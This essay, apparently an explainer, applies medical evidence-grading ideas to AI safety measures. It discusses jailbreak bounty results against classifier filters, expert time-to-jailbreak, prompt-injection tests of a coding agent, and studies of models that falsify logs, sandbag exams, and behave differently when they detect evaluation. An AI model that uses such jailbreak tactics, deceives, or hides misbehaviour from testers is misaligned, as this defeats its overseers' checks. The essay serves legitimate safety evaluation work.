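# How well do AI safety measures work? The evidence from tests, expert judgement and experience

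## What it means for a safety measure to work

AI safety measures are steps people take to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some are technical, such as training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out harmful questions and answers. Measures like these, which stop a model from giving harmful help, are called safeguards. Other measures are company practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or voluntary commitments and laws, such as a duty to report serious incidents. All of them add expense, cause delay or make AI less useful, so it matters whether they reduce harm.

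Nobody yet has a good answer to how well most AI safety measures work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". This is partly because the field is young, but "works" can also mean several things. Medical researchers have argued over these meanings since at least the 1970s and have better terms for distinguishing them.

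### Effects and how to express them

An effect is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, defines it as a contrast between two outcomes for one and the same subject, which may be a person or a whole population: the outcome that follows one action, and the outcome that would have followed another. Write $Y_1$ for the amount of harm with a measure in place and $Y_0$ for the harm over the same period without it. The effect of the measure is

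$$Y_1 - Y_0$$

and for a measure that works this number is negative. The trouble is that only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once a developer has switched on a filter, $Y_0$ belongs to a history that did not take place, and somebody has to estimate it.

Last year's figure can be a poor estimate of $Y_0$, the number of cases there would have been without the measure. In an invented example, a developer counts 100 cases of serious misuse in one year, adds a filter, and counts 120 the next. The filter looks useless or worse, but if the number of users doubled in the meantime, there might have been 200 cases without it, in which case it prevented 80. Greenland calls this error confounding. Its size is $Y_0$ minus last year's figure, here 100 cases, and nobody can observe it directly because it depends on $Y_0$. The error can just as easily make a measure look better than it is, for instance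 if attackers lost interest for unrelated reasons.

The best remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the measure. Outcomes in the group without the measure are used to estimate $Y_0$, and if the groups are large enough, they differ little apart from the measure.

A measure's effect also depends on what it is compared with. Smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, as Greenland points out, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Drug companies have benefited from this. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on judging medical evidence, describes eight trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with an older one given at well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs look less toxic than they were. Similarly, a filter that stops nine attacks in ten on an unprotected model may add almost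 no protection to a model that already refuses most of them.

Where the outcome is an event that either happens or does not, researchers state the effect as a change in risk. With $r_0$ for the risk without the measure and $r_1$ for the risk with it,

$$\text{absolute risk reduction} = r_0 - r_1$$

$$\text{relative risk reduction} = \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0}$$

A relative reduction of 50% can mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the absolute figure is what matters to patients. But *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, cites evidence that relative effects vary less between settings than absolute effects do. Reviewers therefore estimate the absolute reduction by multiplying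 the relative reduction from the studies by the starting risk of the people they care about. A treatment that cuts risk by a quarter lowers an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%.

This procedure is hard to apply to AI. A laboratory may establish that a safeguard cuts successful attacks by 90%, but for most of the worst harms nobody knows $r_0$, so nobody can calculate how many harms the safeguard prevents.

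### From a measure to less harm

Between a measure and a reduction in harm lies a chain of events. Take a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons:

1. Developers adopt the filter.
2. They carry it out properly. It covers every product and every language, and somebody reads the alerts.
3. The system changes: people who try to get dangerous help from it get less.
4. What those people can do changes. They fail at something they would otherwise have managed, instead of turning to another model or a textbook.
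5. Fewer people come to harm.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose half of developers adopt the filter, 80% of those run it properly, it blocks 90% of attempts as it did in the laboratory, and a third of the people it blocks have nowhere else to go. The filter then removes only 12% of the danger (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.33). These figures are made up, and even 12% is too high if dangerous users seek out developers that have no filter. Medical treatments can also remove one cause of death and leave another. Greenland describes a heavy smoker whose lung cancer is cured by chemotherapy, but who soon dies of a heart attack caused by the same smoking.

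Most studies observe a single link. Counting company policies measures adoption, and an audit shows whether staff follow them. Red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make a system fail, shows whether the system has changed. A trial that gives people a hard task with and without a model gives evidence about what they can do. Hardly anyone observes the last link. A good result at one link is a reason to check the next, but it doesn't replace that check.

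### Efficacy, effectiveness and compliance

A measure's efficacy is its effect under test conditions, while its effectiveness is its effect in ordinary use, with real users, attackers and mistakes. *Tempering implementation optimism* phrases these as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" The psychologist Brian Flay set out the distinction for health programmes in 1986. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* concludes from it that efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it. The paper also concludes that if a measure shows no benefit in ordinary use, and nobody tested it under good conditions beforehand, we cannot tell whether the idea or the execution was bad.

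The effect of offering screening can differ widely from the effect of having it. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited for a colonoscopy or not. Many of those invited never went, and in Poland only 33% did. Among everyone invited, the risk of bowel cancer fell by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Among Norwegian participants who had the colonoscopy, the estimated reduction was 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. This estimate is more open to bias because people who attend may differ from those who don't.

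The 45% figure is useful to a patient deciding whether to go, and the 18% figure to a health minister deciding whether to pay for a programme. An AI developer choosing a filter is in roughly the patient's position, while a legislature is in the minister's if it is considering requiring filters and knows that some companies will install them badly.

Compliance is weaker than either. It means that someone did what a rule or promise required, such as publishing a document, running a test or filing a report. It belongs to the first two links of the chain. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are a developer's written rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The count is evidence of adoption, but it is hard to judge from outside whether the frameworks reduce risk or how consistently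 companies follow them, because there is little incident reporting and monitoring.

An organisation can comply fully with a safety requirement and still leave out what makes the measure work. Trials had shown that cardiac rehabilitation helps patients, but the published reports described the programmes so poorly that hospitals went on to offer something substantially different under the same name. A rule that requires "appropriate testing" of AI models similarly allows developers to comply with tests that differ substantially from those shown to work.

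### Surrogate outcomes

When harm is slow to appear or rare, researchers measure a surrogate outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome they care about. Surrogates make medical trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, report estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Much of the evidence on AI safeguards also consists of surrogates, such as the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) and the attack success rate (the share of attempts to defeat a safeguard that succeed).

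Some surrogates are well supported by evidence. Patients cannot feel any benefit from lower blood pressure, but *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that trials have amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes. A new blood-pressure drug therefore only has to lower blood pressure to be considered effective.

Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death after a heart attack, but a drug that suppresses them does not necessarily save lives. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a 1980 trial in which investigators gave one such drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47 others. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for heart recordings had severe irregularities (8%), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo (38%). The investigators correctly concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular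 heartbeats. But by the sixth week nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo, and the recordings did not include them.

They attributed the deaths to chance, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results were not published until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, and doctors widely prescribed related drugs throughout the 1980s. Later trials confirmed that drugs of this class increased mortality. The best known is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes as "both disappointing and hugely influential".

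Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate because trials measured it together with the real outcome. Refusal rates lack that kind of evidence, and there are signs that test scores in general can miss harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks.

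### How medicine grades certainty

The most familiar way for medical reviewers to rate how far they trust an estimate is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They consider all the evidence on one outcome together and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Very low certainty means that the true effect is "likely to be substantially different", according to the training slides in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021). The grade does not indicate how large the effect is, so reviewers can be highly certain that a measure does almost nothing.

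Reviewers start by rating evidence from randomised trials as high and evidence from observational studies as low. Observational studies compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, and their evidence starts lower because the two groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious concern and two for a very serious one, on any of five grounds.

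- Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, for example when the people judging the results knew who had received the treatment.
- Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies, in the people, the treatment, the comparison or the outcome. Surrogates fall under this heading, and a poor one can cost two levels. For the risk of fractures in kidney patients, measures of calcium and phosphate metabolism cost two, while bone density, a better predictor, may cost only one.
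- Imprecision means that the range of plausible effects is too wide for the decision at hand. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range from 6 to 52. A reviewer who thinks that 5 fewer deaths would matter leaves the grade alone. One who sets the bar at 10 lowers it.
- Publication bias arises when unwelcome results stay in the drawer. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, the regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the 36 others, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they had been positive.

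Reviewers can also raise their rating of observational evidence. They may add one level if people with the treatment have less than half or more than twice the risk of those without it, and two levels if the risks differ by more than a factor of five, because hidden differences between the groups seldom produce gaps that wide. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which is enough to add one level. A steady rise in effect with dose can also raise the rating, though reviewers treat it with some caution. Studies once found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but this was because heavy coffee drinkers smoked more and smoking caused the cancer.

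### Why AI strains the method

Under these rules, most evidence on AI safety measures would be rated low from the start, or start high and drop a level or two for indirectness. Four features of the field weaken the evidence further, and the hardest to overcome is the large number of observations needed to measure rare harms.

Suppose that a certain kind of disaster strikes a given company with a probability of 0.3% a year, and that a safety measure halves this to 0.15%. Researchers want to demonstrate the effect by comparing a group with the measure and a group without. They accept the usual error rates: a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of observations per group is

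$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,r_0(1-r_0) + r_1(1-r_1)\,]}{(r_0 - r_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With $r_0 = 0.003$ and $r_1 = 0.0015$ the answer is a little over 15,600 observed years in each group, an observed year being one company watched for one year. In all that time the researchers would expect some 47 disasters without the measure and 23 with it. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks split into two groups of six, the trial would take about 2,600 years. For a common harm the same formula is kind: to show that a measure halves a 30% risk takes 118 observations per group. For the rare and grave harms that worry people most, the harm itself cannot be the measured outcome, and researchers have to fall back on surrogates.

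AI systems also change so fast that a careful trial may describe a model few people still use. Bengio and colleagues observe that the abilities of the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Medicine has a similar problem with glucose monitors for diabetics, which have developed so quickly that guideline writers repeatedly have to choose between discarding studies of obsolete monitors and keeping them as lower-grade evidence.

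The measured effect of an AI safeguard may not hold in later use, because people who want to defeat it can read the published results and adapt. Medical reviewers usually assume that a treatment's relative effect carries over from one group of patients to another, and they are usually right. With AI safeguards, small changes by an attacker can be enough to undo the effect. Researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The closest medical parallel may be the antibody treatments for covid-19. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths. The omicron variant then arrived with an altered spike protein, and laboratory tests indicated that the antibodies no longer neutralised it well. The panel behind the World Health Organization's guidance recommended strongly against the drugs, even though sound trials had supported their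 use against earlier variants.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a difficulty that drug trials do not have with the drug.

Grading the evidence is still worthwhile. Guyatt and colleagues argue in *Core GRADE 5* that even very uncertain evidence is a better basis for decisions than none, and that guideline writers too often say no evidence exists when they have overlooked indirect evidence. The harms of a measure are also easier to establish than its benefits. Reviewers accept a study without a comparison group as strong evidence for harms that only the treatment can cause. For example, one study of more than 97,000 colonoscopies found a bowel perforation rate of 0.85 per 1,000, which is credible without a control group. Similarly, a developer can count the harmless questions that a filter blocks by mistake, since none of them would have been blocked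 without it.

The evidence on AI safety measures comes from laboratory tests of safeguards and training methods, randomised trials with people, surveys of experts, records from systems in use, and experience with laws and voluntary commitments.

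## Laboratory tests of safeguards against misuse

Researchers test a safeguard by red-teaming the model it protects and counting how often the attackers get forbidden answers. These tests cover only the third link in the chain from measure to harm. The results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the attack.

### How researchers build a test

One of the best documented tests concerns a filter made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, which are language models trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. One checks what the user sends, the other checks the model's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. The team generated training examples for them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

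The team first defined the harm as a person without expert training using a chatbot to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need detailed answers to nearly all of the many questions that come up, and the answers would have to be reliable because a novice can't spot mistakes. One leaked answer therefore matters much less than a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. If someone has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer to each question, their chance of getting ten in a row is only 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the chances are no longer independent, because an attack that has worked on one question will probably work on the next.

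For the requests, the team chose ten questions about such weapons whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. The choice of questions affects the results a good deal. Attackers got a passing answer to the easiest question in more than 30 of their reports and to the hardest in only four.

Then the team needs attackers and a budget. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

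Testers must also decide what counts as success. The team put the ten questions to a model without safety training, and a language model turned its answers into a marking scheme. An answer from the guarded system passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical unguarded answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. The best reports did well more by exploiting weaknesses in the marking scheme than by getting past the filter, partly with answers so long that they picked up marks through length alone. One apparent winner had benefited from a fault in how engineers had installed the filter, which is a failure at the second link of the chain.

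Finally, the researchers run the same attacks without the safeguard. Otherwise, a low success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. In a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, most attacks failed even without a filter. The success rate was 16% against a model with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary model and 0.5% against the model with both classifiers.

### What the 2025 filter achieved and what it cost

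The prototype filter that those 183 people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unfit for use. Anthropic then built a version against chemical weapons that needed less compute, and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated attacks. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it.

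An attack success rate depends on both the safeguard and the list of attacks, so a rate from one list is a poor guide to the rate on another. Against the ordinary model, 86% of the attacks on this list succeeded, compared with 14% of those in the bounty sample. The relative reductions with the filter were much closer, at 95% and 96%, as is common in medicine, though they come from two versions of the filter.

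The rate also means little without the number of harmless requests the safeguard refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect score. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people who ask them are affected more than the average suggests. The filter also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

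The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of traffic, while the version with the small increase in refusals had so far been tested only against automated attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by the classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

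The filter had failed as a security measure within a week, because once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it. The attack success rate does not reflect this, since one success in 300,000 attempts is close to zero. The 4.4% figure did not reflect it either, because it came from a fixed list of attacks, whereas people learn from each refusal and change their approach.

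The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the filter during the week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filter and fix the weaknesses they found. The grader also made errors, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, but Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

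Fixed lists are still useful because they are cheap to run and anyone can use the same list to compare two systems, or one system before and after a change. However, developers may tune a safeguard to the list. A common precaution is to hold some attacks back. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 that used techniques absent from the filter's training. A good score on such a set shows that the filter can handle unfamiliar attacks, but not that it can withstand an attacker who is studying it.

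### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer filter, which assesses each answer together with the question that prompted it. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The team had people attack four designs in turn and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

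| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

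The saving in computing is clearly large. (The last column compares the filters with one another, not with the computing needed to run the model.) The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

There is only weak evidence that the final version is harder to break than the older design. The final version had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two were equally strong and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final version would still occur about 15% of the time. The attempts were not independent, which further weakens the comparison. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed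 the questions and the payments partway through.

Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, or for the third design, which put the small filter first. But according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the bounty hunters' failure to find one was a poor guide to what more expert attackers could do.

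### Expert time as a measure

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. Because they have succeeded every time, the institute records how long they take.

Its best-known result compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is a sign of progress, but the size of the increase is uncertain because it rests on one attack per system. The first system also had a publicly known weakness that the experts only had to find and exploit. Without it, the first attack would presumably have taken longer and the ratio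 would have been smaller.

The differences between systems at any one time are at least as striking. Some recent models could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took many hours to break. Models are usually much better defended against requests about biological misuse than against others. Davies (2025), head of the institute's attack team, put the time needed to break these defences at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also rated open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

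More capable models are not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. If so, a test of one company's safeguard shows what level of protection is possible but is weak evidence of how well its competitors' safeguards work.

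Newer results are similar. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, far longer than Davies's figure of 10 minutes for requests outside biology. Defences against hacking requests may have improved, but the article doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal.

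A large drawback of measuring expert time is that it depends on the experts. Another team might take half or twice as long, and the same team gets better with practice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI (2026) instead ran one automated toolkit against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Covering every domain would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The group found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

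All four models faced the same attacks, so the ranking is fairer than one based on the hours different experts spent. The dollar figures are probably too high because they are based on an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten.

### Training the same model twice

Comparing two companies' products makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one safeguard, because the models, their training, the filters and attackers' knowledge of the products all differ. A developer can isolate a filter's effect by switching it off, but measuring the effect of different training data requires building a second version of the model.

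For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained one model on a standard collection of text and others on the same collection after removing documents that might teach biology useful for weapons. The strictest filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. All the models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, with some text repeated to replace what was removed. The unfiltered model therefore lets researchers directly observe $Y_0$, the outcome without the measure, which testers of finished products have to guess.

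The standard test for this comparison was flawed. It is a multiple-choice exam on biology related to weapons, with four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore made two new versions. The first left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and in the second the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

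The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words). They could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so filtering does not protect a model that can search the web.

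Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on whether an attacker lacks computing power or data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has a suitable set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the texts they used, together with the related exams, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle will be getting good data rather than computing power, but nobody has measured this.

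Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own matched experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on others almost unchanged, with a bigger effect in larger models. Most of the loss, though, came from one family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly fell. Undoing the filtering in the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

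Filtering the training data might work better if developers also push the model away from unwanted knowledge during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If this held for large models and truly dangerous material, it would make restoring such knowledge considerably harder, but so far the evidence comes from small models.

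### When no attack succeeds

Some tests end without a single successful attack, which does not mean that the true success rate is zero. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attacks are independent. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

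$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a safeguard has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A safeguard that stops all 30 attacks in a test may still let through one in ten.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads could make it do something harmful. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none of the 720 runs succeeded against any of the models.

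If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound for each model is 3/720, or 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same trick, and a model that resists it once will probably do so again. If only the scenarios are independent, the bound is 3/72, or 4%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but the published figures don't show where.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Those attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against Auto Mode. An outside researcher later reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% in samples of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026).

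Another problem is that only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average in the comparison group, which had no safeguard beyond the models' own training. This is a good result for the models, but it left Auto Mode almost nothing to prevent, so the test provides little evidence of Auto Mode's effect. The same attacks were a better test of OpenAI's automatic review. They succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with the review, a relative reduction of about 69%.

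### From success rates to harm

The risk to the public depends on how many people try, which no laboratory test measures. None of the 183 active attackers in Anthropic's first programme found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate per attacker. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants did, or 0.3%. At that rate, the chance that at least one person would succeed is 3% if ten people with similar skill and patience tried, and about 95% if 1,000 did.

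The attack success rate is also only an indirect measure of harm, since a successful attack may lead to none. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its measure of success does not show whether the model's answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some attacks make the model less competent. Two that Cunningham and colleagues studied cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

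Tests can also overstate how much a safeguard reduces misuse. Someone whom Claude refuses can turn to a model whose safeguards cost $58 to break, but researchers testing Claude would still count the refusal as a success.

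## Laboratory tests of training for better model behaviour

Besides blocking harmful requests, developers train models not to deceive users, flatter them or pursue aims that nobody gave them. Researchers call this alignment training. In one respect it is easier to test than a safeguard in a finished product, because the developer can usually compare the model with a copy from before the training. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and not behave as it does in ordinary use.

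### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers usually test a model on the same scenarios before and after the training and compare how often it misbehaves. The results from before the training serve as $Y_0$, the outcome without the measure. The training must not include the test scenarios, or the model may simply learn the right response to each one. Ideally, the scenarios also differ in kind from the training material. If researchers train a model to admit that it has not finished a programming task and then test it on other programming tasks, they learn little about whether it would falsify a safety record.

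In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding a failure. In one scenario, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the researchers check whether it falsely claims to have solved it. In another, it has to log values that exceed a permitted threshold, and they check whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. A third scenario tests for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, by giving the model an exam in which a high score will have bad consequences for it, such as the loss of some abilities.

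OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) used these scenarios to compare a version of the OpenAI model o3 from late in its training for general ability, before any safety training, with the version OpenAI released. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7% in the log scenario, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the exam scenario. An average of the two would show a large improvement even though one problem got worse. The figures also reflect everything OpenAI did to o3 between the two versions, so they don't show which part of the training made the difference.

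Even the fall in the log scenario is hard to interpret. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In 54.9% of the earlier copy's runs and 2.7% of the released version's, this reasoning dealt with how somebody outside the scenario might monitor or grade the answer, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the reasons OpenAI intended, or it may have learned to stop mentioning graders in its written reasoning. The researchers could not yet tell which. In the second case, it might still falsify a log when nothing suggests that anyone will check.

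The 2025 study gives some reason to worry about this. It found that the released o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that its awareness of being tested affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the remarks to the training for general ability. The share of alignment test runs containing such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training, which included no alignment scenarios. Developers can therefore make later safety tests less trustworthy even if they don't change the tests.

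### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning. Newer models do not always score higher on this measure. Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower count does not necessarily mean less awareness.

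Researchers can also look inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The team recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt as a long list of numbers. The average difference between the two, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\hat{v}$. For any new prompt $x$ with activity $a(x)$, the score

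$$s(x) = a(x) \cdot \hat{v}$$

is high if the activity resembles that for real users and low if it resembles that for evaluators.

To check the score, they applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. Every model had at least one layer at which the score put a randomly chosen conversation and test question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the models represent the difference, though the figure is somewhat flattering because it comes from each model's best layer, and at several layers the score did worse than chance. The score may also partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and real conversations.

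The models rarely mentioned tests in their answers. A second language model graded the answers for signs of evaluation awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The models were also not noticeably more likely to mention a test on prompts where their internal activity looked more test-like (the rank correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer, where 1 would be perfect agreement). However, they tended to mention tests more when the researchers artificially pushed the internal activity towards the evaluator side. So the internal signal can affect what a model writes, but the fact that a model doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the signal is absent.

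The problem may grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests, and that this ability improves predictably with size, following a power law. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

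### Does awareness change the results?

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognising the test does no harm. To check this, researchers have to change how aware the model is of being tested and keep the rest of the test the same.

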